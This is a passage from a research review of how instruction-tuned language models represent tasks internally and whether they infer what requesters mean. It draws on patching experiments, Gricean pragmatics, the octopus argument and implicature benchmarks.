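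There are far too many paths to check, so they followed only the connections to which each head gave the most attention. They kept the paths that, on their own, would have put the right answer among the top 100 tokens. More of these paths usually started at the last instruction token than at any other token they examined. The flying task was an exception. More paths started at the first full stop in its instruction, because the main request was already complete there and the second sentence was only a request for "yes" or "no".

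In the earliest layers, the paths used nearly the same heads for different instructions, but in later layers the heads differed from task to task. Bigoulaeva and colleagues conclude that an instruction vector selects which later heads process the input. They believe that base models form similar vectors, but these vectors can select paths only after instruction tuning.

Their results don't fully support the claim about tuning. Patching helped the base models about as much as the tuned ones on most tasks, and on the flying task it helped the smaller base model much more. The researchers recorded which heads were active but didn't block any to see whether the answer changed. Memory limits restricted the path analysis to the 1B models, and all the instructions were simple and clearly separated from their inputs. Larger models may process longer instructions differently, especially when the request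 and the text it applies to are mixed together.

Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Rewired or Gated?*, provide some support for the idea that tuning redirects existing paths. They studied prompts that contradict what a model learned during pretraining. In these cases, a small number of heads determine whether the model relies on the prompt or on what it learned. Tuning changed how strongly these heads acted but mostly didn't replace them, and the parts involved before and after tuning had an overlap of 0.60 to 0.82. However, choosing between two sources of facts is a different problem from working out which task to perform.

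### Before the input or just before the answer

Other experiments suggest that the network prepares for a task much later. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Gemma 3 base models prompts made of solved examples, such as "Q: true A: false" for antonyms, followed by a new word and "A:". They then inserted activations from these prompts into prompts without examples.

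Activations from the final colon, just before the answer, usually enabled the model to perform the task. Activations from other markers, such as "Q" or the line break before "A", rarely did, although a linear probe could identify the task from any of them almost perfectly. Li and colleagues conclude that information about the task is present throughout the prompt, but that the network makes it usable "just in time" for the answer.

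When a prompt asked for several different tasks in a row, activations at the final colon represented only the first task. Activations for each later task formed at the comma before its answer. Two counting tasks didn't fit the pattern, since activations from the final colon restored less than half of the accuracy the models achieved with 32 examples.

The two projects mostly measured different things, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the finding that task information is already useful at the end of an instruction. An instruction is complete at its last token, whereas each solved example adds more evidence about the task, and the model can still draw on all of the examples when it reaches the final colon. The projects also defined success differently. If a patch moved the right answer from thousandth place to tenth, Bigoulaeva and colleagues would record a gain of about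 0.1, similar to many in the table above, while Li and colleagues would record a failure because they required the exact answer.

The results also differ less than the phrase "just in time" suggests. Li and colleagues could partly restore the task by taking activations from the colon after "Q", which comes before the new word, and inserting them at the final colon. The network may therefore collect information about the task early and make it fully usable later. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) notes that researchers define task vectors in different ways, sometimes with contradictory results. To settle the question, someone would have to patch both positions in the same model, using the same instructions and the same measure.

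### Instructions and solved examples

A user can ask for a capital city by writing "Map a country to its capital city" or by giving a few countries with their capitals. *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* (Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues, 2025) tested whether both prompts produce the same activity inside the network. It used function vectors, a method that other researchers had developed for prompts containing solved examples.

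To build a function vector, they started with prompts for one task that the model answered correctly, and averaged the output of each attention head at the last token. They then inserted each average into an uninformative prompt and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. For solved examples, the uninformative prompt had shuffled answers. For instructions, it had unrelated text or the instruction for another task. They selected the 20 heads that raised the probability most across tasks and added their averages together:

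$$v_t = \sum_{h \in A} \bar{a}_h^{\,t}$$

Here $A$ is the set of 20 heads, $\bar{a}_h^{\,t}$ is the average output of head $h$ on task $t$, and $v_t$ is the function vector. The researchers added this vector to the model's activations about a third of the way through its layers as it processed an input with no instruction. In the best models, accuracy over about 50 simple tasks rose from below 20% to above 50%.

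These vectors came from the last token of the prompt, after the input. So when the prompt contains an instruction, the model has usable information about the task just before it answers, as Li and colleagues found when the prompt contained examples. This makes it more likely that the network uses both early and late representations.

Instructions and examples relied mostly on different heads. The two sets of 20 heads had seven in common in the Llama models with 3 billion weights and four in those with 8 billion. That is still more than chance would produce, since two random sets of 20 from the larger models' 1,024 heads would share fewer than one on average. Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, but in some models adding the same vector twice worked about as well as adding both. So part of the benefit came from a stronger push in the same direction, not from extra information.

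Tuning made the vectors from instructions more effective. In OLMo-2 7B, they improved after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference training, while a final round of reinforcement learning made little difference. Vectors from solved examples worked well even in the base model.

Davidson and colleagues also took vectors that tuned models had formed from instructions and added them to the corresponding base models. In three base models, accuracy rose nearly as much as it had in the tuned versions, but the Llama 3.2 models gained little or got slightly worse. Where the transfer worked, the base model could perform the task and only lacked a strong enough signal to do so. Together with the probe results, this suggests that tuning improves the step between registering an instruction and acting on it. The tasks had very short answers, though, so it's unclear whether this holds for requests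 for a letter or a summary.

### The influence of instruction words

Before these patching experiments, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *From Language Modeling to Instruction Following*, measured how much each word of a prompt affects the response. They compared LLaMA, a base model with seven billion weights, with Vicuna, a tuned version of it. They defined the importance of a prompt token $x_n$ to a response token $y_m$ as the fall in probability when the prompt token is missing:

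$$I_{n,m} = P(y_m \mid \text{context}) - P(y_m \mid \text{context without } x_n)$$

Removing every token in turn would take too long, so they estimated these differences from gradients. They then combined the estimates into one score per prompt token, designed to be higher when the token influences more of the response. The table shows average scores for the instruction words in three collections of requests. For the last two columns, people judged whether each of Vicuna's responses addressed the request, regardless of whether its facts were right.

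| Requests from | LLaMA | Vicuna | Vicuna, request followed | Vicuna, request not followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 0.94 | 1.13 | 1.23 | 0.89 |
| LIMA | 1.27 | 1.56 | 1.62 | 1.28 |
| MT-Bench | 1.18 | 1.34 | 1.46 | 0.93 |

One prompt asked for the tone of an email. Vicuna and LLaMA both began by copying the email, but only Vicuna went on to analyse its tone. The instruction words influenced Vicuna's whole response, while the words of the email mattered mainly where Vicuna was copying them.

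The groups overlap more than the averages suggest, because scores within each group typically varied by about 0.5. The higher scores may also be partly an effect of following the request rather than a cause. Wu and colleagues scored each model on its own responses, and a response that carries out a request naturally contains words that are hard to predict without the request.

Their analysis of attention heads used the heads' weights, not the responses, to work out which pairs of words each head tends to connect. After tuning, more of these pairs involved verbs common in instructions, mainly in the lower and middle layers, with no similar increase for ordinary verbs.

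*Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (2023) also found that adding an instruction to a sentence changed the attention patterns of LLaMA and two tuned versions of it. This difference shrank in LLaMA's deeper layers but grew in those of the tuned models. A meaningless prefix did not produce the same effect, so the tuned models weren't just reacting to extra text.

The change also seems specific to requests. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) reports that base models and their tuned versions produce similar activations at the same depth for ordinary web text, but that their activations differ much more in the later layers for prompts that test instruction following. This difference may be smaller in newer models, since many base models now see instruction data before fine-tuning.

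### Position and meaning

Attention tends to favour nearby tokens, so instruction words near the end of a prompt might have a strong influence simply because of their position. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Instruction Anchor* with multimodal models, which process images as well as text. They gave the models a picture and a passage that supported different answers, with an instruction to use one of them.

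The instruction came after the picture and passage, so its tokens could attend to both. The researchers blocked attention between groups of tokens, three layers at a time. Blocking the instruction's attention to the picture or passage made the models much less likely to use the right source. Blocking the response's direct attention to the picture or passage had little effect, so most of the relevant information seems to have passed through the instruction's tokens.

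To separate the effect of meaning from that of position, Zhang and colleagues compared two parts of the instruction, both close to the response. One specified whether to use the picture or the passage, and the other specified a format, such as a one-word answer. Blocking the connections to the source words greatly reduced the models' use of the right source, while blocking those to the format words had little effect. The results still supported meaning as the explanation when the researchers swapped the order of the two parts.

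The researchers could predict which source the models would use from the instruction tokens' activations in the deeper layers in more than 95% of cases. A small number of heads were responsible for much of this choice. Blocking 5% of the heads they had identified made the models much worse at using the right source without damaging their general abilities, and strengthening selected heads corrected up to about 60% of failures.

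This is good evidence that proximity alone doesn't explain the influence of instruction words, at least in multimodal models. But the experiment measured only which source the models used, and the format words were irrelevant to that choice. They might matter just as much for the length of the answer.

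## What communicative intent is, and the argument that written pairs teach it

The instructions in the experiments on network activations, such as "state its antonym", mostly spell out what to do, but ordinary requests leave more for the reader to infer. Someone who types "Can you summarise this?" above a news article is literally asking whether the reader is able to summarise it, but wants a summary and probably has a use for it that the message doesn't mention. If written pairs teach a model what people want from their requests, the model has to learn that the question is a request for a summary, and perhaps also to infer what the summary is for.

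### Meaning something by an utterance

The philosopher H. P. Grice gave the best-known account of what a speaker means. *Meaning* (Grice, 1957) starts with two uses of the word "mean". Spots on the skin can mean measles, but nobody means anything by them. When a conductor rings a bus bell three times to signal that the bus is full, the conductor means something by the rings, and may be wrong about whether the bus is full.

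Grice reached a definition of this second kind of meaning by rejecting simpler ones. A man who leaves someone else's handkerchief at a murder scene wants the detective to believe something, but he doesn't mean anything by the handkerchief, since his plan depends on hiding his intention. Herod, showing Salome the head of John the Baptist, wants her to believe that John is dead and to see that he wants this. But the head would convince her whatever she thought of Herod's intentions, so he isn't telling her that John is dead.

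According to Grice, a speaker means something by an utterance if they intend it to have an effect on an audience, partly by getting the audience to recognize that intention. Communicative intent is the effect the speaker wants to have in this way.

The intended effect of a request is an action. Grice imagines wanting a greedy visitor to leave. Throwing a banknote out of the window will work even if the visitor never realises why it was thrown, but pointing at the door works only if the visitor understands what the host wants. Prompting a base model is like throwing the banknote. Writing "TL;DR:" under an article makes a summary the likely continuation, whether or not the network represents that someone wants one. Asking an assistant for a summary is like pointing at the door, because it relies on the assistant recognising what the user wants.

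Grice adds that recognising the intention has to give the hearer a reason to act. If a man blushed automatically whenever he recognised a special grunt, the grunt still wouldn't mean anything, because he couldn't choose whether to blush. A language model might produce summaries just as automatically, and we couldn't tell from the summaries alone whether it did. It is easier to test the narrower question of whether the model forms an internal state that tracks what the requester wants, and whether this state affects the response.

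### What "Can you summarise this?" asks for

Searle (1979) writes in *Indirect speech acts*, first published in 1975, that speakers in the simplest cases mean exactly what they say, while in other cases they also mean something more. Someone who says "I want you to do it" describes a wish, but mainly as a way of making a request. "Can you summarise this?" is also an indirect request, phrased as a question. As the University of Edinburgh's *Language as action* explains for a similar example, the hearer reasons that the speaker probably isn't checking an ability that is already obvious, and so must want something else.

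In *Responding to Indirect Speech Acts* (1979), the psychologist Herbert Clark points out that "Yes, I can" is not enough when someone asks "Can you tell me what time it is?", because it ignores the request. The reply "It's six" is sufficient on its own, because giving the time also shows that the hearer can give it.

In one experiment, a woman telephoned shops in the San Francisco area and asked about their closing time. The table shows the replies to four of her questions, each asked at 30 shops. A few replies fit none of the categories.

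| Question | Only yes or no | Yes or no, and the time | Only the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could you tell me what time you close tonight? | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| Would you mind telling me what time you close tonight? | 0% | 23% | 70% |
| Do you close before seven tonight? | 13% | 57% | 27% |
| I was wondering whether you close before seven tonight? | 3% | 60% | 37% |

When a caller asked shopkeepers a question beginning "Could you tell me", none of them answered the literal question, because the phrase is such a common way to make a request. "Do you close before seven tonight?" is less common as a way to make a request, so most shopkeepers answered the literal question, but 84% also gave the closing time, which the caller hadn't mentioned.

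The same words can also be a serious question about ability. Clark compares asking for the square root of 10 when the listener has a table of square roots open with asking when the listener is reading a newspaper. Only the second listener might be unable to answer. "Can you summarise this?" becomes a serious question if the user has attached a badly scanned letter that the assistant may not be able to read.

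The caller was collecting data for an experiment and presumably didn't plan to visit any of the shops. The shopkeepers recognised her request and satisfied it without knowing its purpose. We can therefore separate three things in a request for a summary:

- **The literal content:** a question about whether the assistant is able to summarise the article.
- **What the requester wants done:** the assistant should write a summary.
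- **The wider goal:** the requester wants to decide whether to read the article, for example, or to brief a manager.

Grice counts only the primary intention as part of what a speaker means. If the requester wants a summary to brief a manager, the communicative intent is to get the summary, and the briefing is a further purpose. Such purposes still help hearers choose between interpretations. As Grice notes, a man who calls for a "pump" at a fire doesn't want a bicycle pump.

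The wider goal also affects which response is most useful. A person who types "Can you summarise this?" may have no length in mind. In that case, an annotator who writes three sentences is judging what would probably help, rather than working out what length the person intended.

A hearer can understand what a speaker needs but misread the request. *The Singleton Fallacy* (Sahlgren and Carlsson, 2021) describes a person carrying something heavy who calls out "door!" A bystander who takes the load but leaves the door shut has made this mistake. InstructGPT made the opposite mistake when it wrote a shopping list for stuffed zucchini. The result was recognisably a shopping list, but it included chopped zucchini pulp as an item to buy.

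### Recognising an intent and having one

Recognising what someone else wants is different from wanting something. Sahlgren and Carlsson (2021) argued that a language model has no will or intent of its own, because it produces text only when prompted and its user usually supplies the intent. They still thought it could learn a great deal about language.

Sahlgren and Carlsson also imagine a simple chatbot that phones restaurants to book a table. It follows a plan and sorts the replies it hears into a few types of intent, perhaps using only a script. If understanding language only meant recognising intent, this chatbot would understand language better than a model with near-human reading comprehension. They find that absurd and conclude that understanding is not a single ability. The example also shows that a script may be enough to "recognise intent" when someone has already listed the possible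 intents.

Whether a more capable model has intentions of its own depends partly on what counts as an intention. Sahlgren and Carlsson favour the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we can attribute intentions to a system when doing so is the best way to explain and predict its behaviour. On this view, a sufficiently complex assistant could have intentions even though its outputs also have a complete mechanical explanation.

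Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, discuss a thought experiment that casts doubt on judging intelligence by behaviour alone. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that stores a reply to anything a judge might ask. It would behave like an intelligent adult, but most philosophers deny that it would be intelligent, because it only looks up answers. By the same reasoning, replies that seem purposeful don't establish that a system has purposes. Millière and Buckner argue that language models are more than Blockheads because they can combine patterns from their training data into new outputs. However, a system with this flexibility might still have no intentions.

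The case for written pairs requires a model to recognise what a requester wants, but it doesn't require the model to want anything itself, so it doesn't depend on this dispute.

### Whether text alone gives access to intent

According to Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, a model cannot learn even to recognise intent from text alone. (NLU is short for natural language understanding.) They define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents that people use them to evoke:

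$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Here $E$ is the set of expressions, $I$ is the set of intents, and $M$ contains the pairs of an expression and an intent that belong together. Understanding an expression means finding the intent that goes with it. A hearer does this using the expression's conventional meaning, knowledge of the situation and guesses about the speaker's state of mind. For example, if a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon", the hearer has to work out that this means posing with a hand inside the coat. A model trained only on text has access to $E$ but not to $I$, so Bender and Koller conclude that it can't learn the relation between them.

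They illustrate this with a story about two people, A and B, stranded on separate islands and connected by a telegraph cable. An octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but is very good at statistics, and learns to predict how B replies to A. Then it cuts the cable and poses as B. It manages small talk, but when A describes a catapult for coconuts, it can only send back the kind of praise B used to send. When a bear chases A and A asks how to make a weapon from sticks, the octopus has no useful answer.

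Sahlgren and Carlsson object that this octopus has read very little. If it had tapped a transatlantic internet cable for 20 years, it would have read plenty about bears and sticks. Bender and Koller had already argued that the amount of text makes no difference, because people keep forming new intents and the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies. But they assume that a learner without access to intents can't generalise well enough to handle new ones.

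Bender and Koller gave a version of the bear request to GPT-2, which replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current assistants can give sensible advice in such cases, although many have also learned from images and all have had training beyond predicting web text. Good answers wouldn't refute the argument. Bender and Koller consider the possibility that models trained on separate texts in two languages could learn to translate accurately. They write that this would seem to contradict their view, but that they could also conclude that accurate translation doesn't require understanding.

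Sahlgren and Carlsson also argue that intentions must affect the words people choose, since otherwise nobody could communicate. A model trained on the words can learn these effects. This is a good reply to the claim that text contains no information about intent, but if two intents lead people to write the same words, a model can't tell them apart from the words alone.

Instruction tuning is a borderline case for Bender and Koller's argument. The model still learns only to predict text, and the octopus had already seen many of A's requests with B's replies. But Bender and Koller make exceptions for datasets that specify how two texts are related and for unit tests in computer code. Code alone doesn't show what a program does when it runs. A unit test gives an input and the output the program should produce, so a learner that knew how to interpret such tests could learn part of what the code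 means.

An instruction-response pair can work in a similar way. When someone requests a summary, the instruction corresponds to the program, the article to the input and the summary to the output. The pair contains what the requester wanted, which would be impossible if the request were to open a window. So even if Bender and Koller are right about language in general, a model might learn from such pairs what people want when they ask for text. It would have more trouble when a good response depends on something outside the text, such as which words a seven-year-old will find hard.

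### Inferring the author of a text

Predicting text may already require some inference about intent. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) notes that most training documents have individual authors, each with beliefs, desires and intentions. The opening of a document provides evidence about its author, which helps to predict the rest. Andreas claims that language models sometimes form partial representations of these mental states, and that the representations influence what the models write next, much as the mental states influence what an author writes.

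To show how this could happen, Andreas invented an encyclopedia with three types of author. The first type believes one set of statements, the second believes another, and the third believes both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without labelling the authors. A simple classifier could then identify the type of author with 98% accuracy from the network's activations at the fifth token. Setting the network's initial state to the average for the first type made it produce that type's statements 89% of the time.

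This network had no consistent beliefs of its own, since its articles were divided almost evenly between the three types. Andreas therefore denies that the model as a whole is an agent with communicative intent. But the model can imitate one of its authors when the context or a researcher selects that author.

A 2017 experiment that Andreas cites found something similar in real text. Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Ilya Sutskever trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. A single unit in the network came to track whether a review was favourable, and predicted this with 92% accuracy. Fixing the unit at a high or low value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews.

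In both experiments, a network learned about the author without labels and used what it had learned. But neither experiment shows a network recognising communicative intent in Grice's sense. The encyclopedia's authors differ only in what they believe, and a favourable tone is a property of the words as well as an aim of the writer. Some of Andreas's other examples come from text-davinci-002, a model that Andreas credits to the InstructGPT project, so they can't show what pretraining alone achieves.

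Instruction-response pairs also have two authors, the requester and the annotator. The model predicts the annotator's words, so the requester's wishes matter only as far as they affected what the annotator wrote. Andreas suggests that labelling even a small number of documents with their authors' beliefs and goals might improve language models. Written pairs contain no such labels, only a response from someone who tried to serve the requester's goal.

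### The argument from written pairs

The argument that written pairs teach a model to recognise intent has four premises:

1. People make requests to achieve something that their words don't fully state.
2. The annotator works out what that is.
3. The response is evidence of what the annotator concluded.
4. When a model has to fit many varied pairs, representing what requesters want works better than memorising wordings.

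If all four are true, training on the pairs should push a model towards recognising intent, even though no pair states one.

There is good evidence for the premise that requests leave things out, including the shopkeepers who gave a closing time to a caller who had only asked about seven o'clock. According to Ouyang and colleagues, only about a quarter of the prompts used to train InstructGPT's supervised model contained explicit constraints, such as a maximum length. Some prompts didn't name a task. A user might type the opening of a story about a frog, and the annotator would have to infer that the user wanted it continued. The premise is weaker for requests to translate a single word or choose from listed options, because they leave little to work out.

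**Annotators interpret requests imperfectly.** Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the annotators were not the users and may have misread what users intended. Annotators also couldn't see where a customer would use the response. The test prompts all came from customers, and annotators marked the intent as unclear in 7.9% of them. This figure doesn't measure how often annotators were wrong, because they may interpret an unclear prompt correctly or confidently misunderstand one that seems clear.

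Annotators agreed about 73% of the time on which of the models' outputs was better, but this isn't conclusive either. Two people can understand a request the same way and prefer different answers, or they can share a misunderstanding.

Annotators wrote 89% of the training prompts themselves, so the gap between annotator and user hardly arises for most of the data. An annotator who wrote an instruction together with several inputs and responses didn't have to infer a stranger's intention. The responses therefore reflect the writer's intention more reliably, but the writer had made up the task and didn't need the result. Bender and Koller have a similar complaint about crowdsourced datasets, whose questions no particular person really wanted to ask.

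OpenAI's guideline to answer the question users meant to ask is at most indirect evidence for this premise, because the published excerpt comes from the instructions for judging finished models. The people who wrote responses also had to infer what users wanted, but they may not have seen this guideline, since the instructions changed during the project. The judges were also told to favour asking for clarification when a request was too confusing, whereas the writers skipped such prompts.

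**One response can fit several intents.** Suppose two people ask for a one-sentence summary of the article about the Mill Lane footbridge. One walks across the bridge to work, and the other tracks the council's spending. An annotator writes, "The Mill Lane footbridge is closed until April because of rot, and repairs will cost $240,000." The sentence suits both readers, so you can't tell from it which of them the annotator had in mind, if either.

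Bayes' theorem gives the strength of this evidence. For a request $r$ (including its input), a response $y$ and two possible intents $i_1$ and $i_2$,

$$\frac{P(i_1 \mid r, y)}{P(i_2 \mid r, y)} = \frac{P(y \mid i_1, r)}{P(y \mid i_2, r)} \times \frac{P(i_1 \mid r)}{P(i_2 \mid r)}$$

If the annotator would be equally likely to write the sentence for either reader, the first ratio on the right is 1 and the response gives no evidence about which one the annotator had in mind. If the response left out the cost, and the annotator was five times as likely to leave it out when writing for the walker, the odds in favour of the walker would increase fivefold. Responses therefore usually give strong evidence about what the annotator thought the requester wanted done, such as summarising, and weaker evidence about the wider goal. They also reflect carelessness, as when an annotator miscopied a number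 of jobless claims.

More pairs help a model distinguish goals if other parts of the text contain clues to them. For example, if people who mention walking to work tend to get summaries that leave out the cost, a model can learn that connection. If two goals always lead to the same responses, no number of pairs can teach the model to distinguish them, but it doesn't need to in order to predict the response.

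**The argument's weakest premise is that fitting the pairs requires recognising intent.** A model may be able to memorise them instead. The largest InstructGPT model had about 14 million weights for each supervised training prompt, and Millière and Buckner point out that deep networks can memorise millions of examples with random labels, which follow no rule. A low loss on the training pairs therefore doesn't show that a model has learned what requesters want. Millière and Buckner recommend treating Blockhead-style memorisation, in which a system looks up stored responses, as the default explanation and looking for evidence against it.

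Responses to unfamiliar kinds of request provide some evidence that models learn what a request is asking for, rather than just memorising wordings. At least 96% of InstructGPT's fine-tuning data was in English, but when Ouyang and colleagues asked the model in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, it wrote one in French. GPT-3 continued the same prompt with three more requests for stories. Memorised English wordings couldn't have produced the French story. However, the researchers chose this prompt to illustrate the ability, and InstructGPT sometimes answered non-English requests in English. It had also been through preference training, which may have contributed.

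A model that doesn't memorise its training examples may still rely on shortcuts. It could learn that a word like "summarise" next to a long text calls for a short text with the same names in it. This rule would work for almost every request for a summary, including new ones, without the model representing what anyone wanted the summary for. Adding more kinds of task makes memorisation harder, but each new task may come with its own cue. Training discourages a shortcut only if the data contains enough cases where the cue is present but the right response is different, such as a request to translate the sentence "Can you summarise this?"

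One of InstructGPT's mistakes fits this objection. When Ouyang and colleagues asked it, "Why is it important to eat socks after meditating?", it offered several theories, including that eating a sock helps the brain leave its meditative state. A person who understood what people usually want from a question would correct the false assumption, as OpenAI's guidelines for judges required. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few questions of this kind. If so, the model had learned what an answer to a "why" question looks like better than why people ask such questions.

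Two results would strongly support the shortcut explanation. One is that models tuned with misleading or nearly empty instructions do as well on held-out tasks as models tuned with accurate ones. The other is that a tuned model keeps responding to the same cue words after the context has changed what the requester wants. Suppose a user writes, "I'm choosing software for my office. Can you summarise scanned letters?" A model that relies on the word "summarise" might ask for the letters or invent a summary. A model that recognises the intent would explain what it can do. It would also summarise a long report for someone who pastes it in and writes only, "I have two minutes before the meeting. What do I need to know?"

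## Whether tuned models respond to what an instruction means

A model that only reacts to words such as "summarise" should struggle when speakers don't state what they mean. Someone who answers a party invitation with "I have to work" means no, and linguists call this kind of unstated message an implicature. Most implicatures aren't requests, but recognising one takes much the same skill as recognising that "Can you summarise this?" is a request. Researchers can therefore use implicatures to test whether tuned models work out what people mean.

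### Indirect answers

Ruis, Khan and colleagues (2022), in *The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding*, tested language models on 600 short exchanges in which someone answers a yes-or-no question indirectly. For each exchange, a model received two descriptions, one ending "which means no" and the other "which means yes". The model was marked correct if it gave the right description a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%, and people averaged 86.2%.

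The researchers compared base models, a model fine-tuned on dialogue, models such as T0 trained on instructions that each covered a whole dataset, and commercial models trained on instructions that varied from example to example. The table shows some of the scores, averaged over six wordings of the prompt.

| Model | Training | No solved examples | Five solved examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B | base | 57.7% | 68.7% |
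| Cohere 52B | base | 58.5% | 65.1% |
| BlenderBot 2.7B | dialogue | 53.4% | 53.3% |
| T0 11B | instructions for whole datasets | 55.6% | 47.0% |
| Flan-T5 11B | instructions for whole datasets | 60.8% | 61.7% |
| Cohere-command 52B | varied instructions | 60.2% | 75.4% |
| text-davinci-001 | varied instructions | 72.3% | 74.5% |
| GPT-4 | varied instructions | 81.8% | 82.0% |

Models tuned on varied instructions did best, and GPT-4 reached 86.5% when its prompt included five examples with the reasoning written out. Reasoning also helped when the wording was misleading. In one exchange, someone asks whether there is a bus to the station and is told "You can't rely on it", which implies that there is one. GPT-4 answered no with all six prompts, perhaps because of "can't", but answered correctly with five of them when it reasoned first.

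Ruis and colleagues suggest that variety is the important factor. If every example has its own instruction, each is in effect a new task, and they think this makes the ability appear in smaller models. Their hypothesis is weaker than the argument from written pairs, in which the ability comes from annotators' judgements about what people want. If variety is enough, varied pairs written by a model might work as well.

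The comparison's main weakness is that OpenAI and Cohere had not published how they trained these models. OpenAI had probably also used preference training on some of its models, and GPT-4 may differ from GPT-3 in size, data and much else. T0 and Flan-T5 were also far smaller than the largest commercial models, so templates can't be the only cause of their low scores.

The cleanest comparison is between the two Cohere models, which according to Ruis and colleagues differ only in instruction tuning. The tuned model scored barely higher than the untuned one without solved examples, but 10 points higher with five. The examples seem to have helped mainly by showing the format, since randomizing their answers did not lower the tuned model's score. This is good evidence that tuning on varied instructions helped with indirect answers, but it comes from one pair of models.

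### Pretraining, supervised tuning and preference training

Open models allow a better test because researchers can compare the same model at each stage of training. In *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave models a question with two possible replies. Asked "Are you going to the gym?", a colleague might admit to having slacked off lately or joke, "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" Both replies mean yes, and the model had to explain what the speaker intended by each one and why someone might prefer it to the other.

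GPT-4.1 then judged which of two models had given the better explanation. The table shows how often each stage beat the one before it.

| Model | Supervised tuning beat base | Preference training beat supervised tuning |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 7B | 73.1% | 80.2% |
| OLMo-2 13B | 72.4% | 76.9% |
| OLMo-2 32B | 43.2% | 92.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.7% | 68.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61.3% | 90.4% |

Supervised tuning usually helped, though it made the largest OLMo model worse. Preference training helped every model. Some of these gains may come from better writing, because preference training teaches a model to produce responses that judges like, and the test rewarded explanations that a judge liked. The base models needed a prompt with sample answers from an assistant to respond usefully at all.

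Yu and colleagues also repeated the test of indirect answers on newer base models, without solved examples. OLMo-2 7B scored 71.7% and OLMo-2 32B scored 75.5%, compared with 57.7% for the much larger GPT-3. The two OLMo models did about as well as the tuned text-davinci-001. Yu and colleagues credit better pretraining. Instruction data in mid-training could also have contributed, as could exposure to the test's exchanges, which have been public since 2020.

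Tuned models have also improved. In *PragReST* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026), the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B scored 80.3% and 82.7% on the same exchanges. Each model then generated its own practice questions about implied meaning and answered them by considering what the speaker would have said if they had meant something else, so people wrote none of the new training pairs. Supervised tuning on these answers raised the 14B model's score to 85.2%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 86.5%, which matched the human score.

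### When the context decides the meaning

Models do worse when the same words can mean several things. In *DRInQ*, Arai and Ren (2026) kept a question fixed and changed the situation. "Don't you feel cold?" is a request to close the window if a timid guest says it to a host sitting in a draught, but in another situation it could be an offer to turn on the heating. Each item had five interpretations, all reasonable in some context.

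On 400 difficult items, people averaged 88%. The best of 12 models, OpenAI's o3, scored 67%, and most of the others about 60%. Arai and Ren chose these items partly because models and people had disagreed on them, so the gap would be smaller on ordinary items. Some of the models' mistakes came from reading too much into a remark. When an older sibling offered to carry a struggling younger sibling's shopping, one model chose the interpretation "You clearly can't handle that by yourself."

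A model may score well on questions about what a speaker implies without understanding the speaker. In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a speaker who says "some" implies "not all", then repeated the question without showing them what the speaker had said. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B still got every item right, perhaps because they found the "not all" statements plausible on their own.

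The same researchers tested implicatures from recorded conversations, including some that the speaker later withdrew. "We're close to the golf course" suggests that the speaker plays there, until the speaker adds that the house is taking up their time. To pass, a model had to accept the suggestion at first and then rate it as less likely after the withdrawal. The best model, Qwen 3 32B with reasoning, passed 40% of the time, compared with 72% for people. GPT-5.4 passed only 32%, although it almost always kept its judgement when the added remark was irrelevant.

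The scoring makes this gap look larger than it is. A person accepted a suggestion by rating it above their own average, but a model had to rate it more likely true than false, so a cautious model would score worse than an equally cautious person. Developers have also released stronger models since these tests.

Longer reasoning does not always help a model infer what a speaker meant. In *Entertain, then Cancel*, Kou, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied how long models reasoned before answering, without changing their weights. In 30 of 40 open models, and in GPT-5, reasoning made at least one of two common inferences less likely: "not all" from "some", or "not both" from "or". GPT-5 inferred "not all" from "some" 20.6 percentage points less often with high reasoning effort than with minimal effort. DeepSeek-V4 changed in the opposite direction.

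Qwen3-8B made the "not all" inference more often after 128 tokens of reasoning than with none, but less often after 1,024 tokens. The everyday meaning seems to have come first in its reasoning, followed by logical grounds for rejecting it. But full reasoning raised the same model's accuracy by 17.5 points on one set of indirect answers. Whether a tuned model takes a sentence literally can therefore depend on how much reasoning the user allows, as well as on its training.

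### Irrelevant and misleading instructions

The best-known evidence against models understanding instructions comes from experiments that replace good instructions with bad ones. In *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, Webson and Pavlick (2021) wrote more than 30 prompt templates for judging whether one sentence follows from another. Some asked a proper question, such as whether we are justified in saying that the second sentence is true. Others asked a misleading question, such as whether the text was sports news, or put an irrelevant remark about fish stock between the two sentences.

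The models were trained on between 4 and 256 solved examples with each template, except for GPT-3, which had the examples in its prompt. All of them, including GPT-3 and the instruction-tuned T0 models, learned about as fast with irrelevant templates as with proper ones. Most models did worse with at least one kind of misleading template, and nearly all did worse when given only the two sentences, so they weren't ignoring the templates completely.

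These results are weaker evidence than they seem that models ignore what an instruction means, because the solved examples also showed what the task was. A person who had seen 32 pairs of sentences with the right answers could also learn to ignore a remark about fish stock. The test without solved examples is better, and in it only the T0 models scored much above chance.

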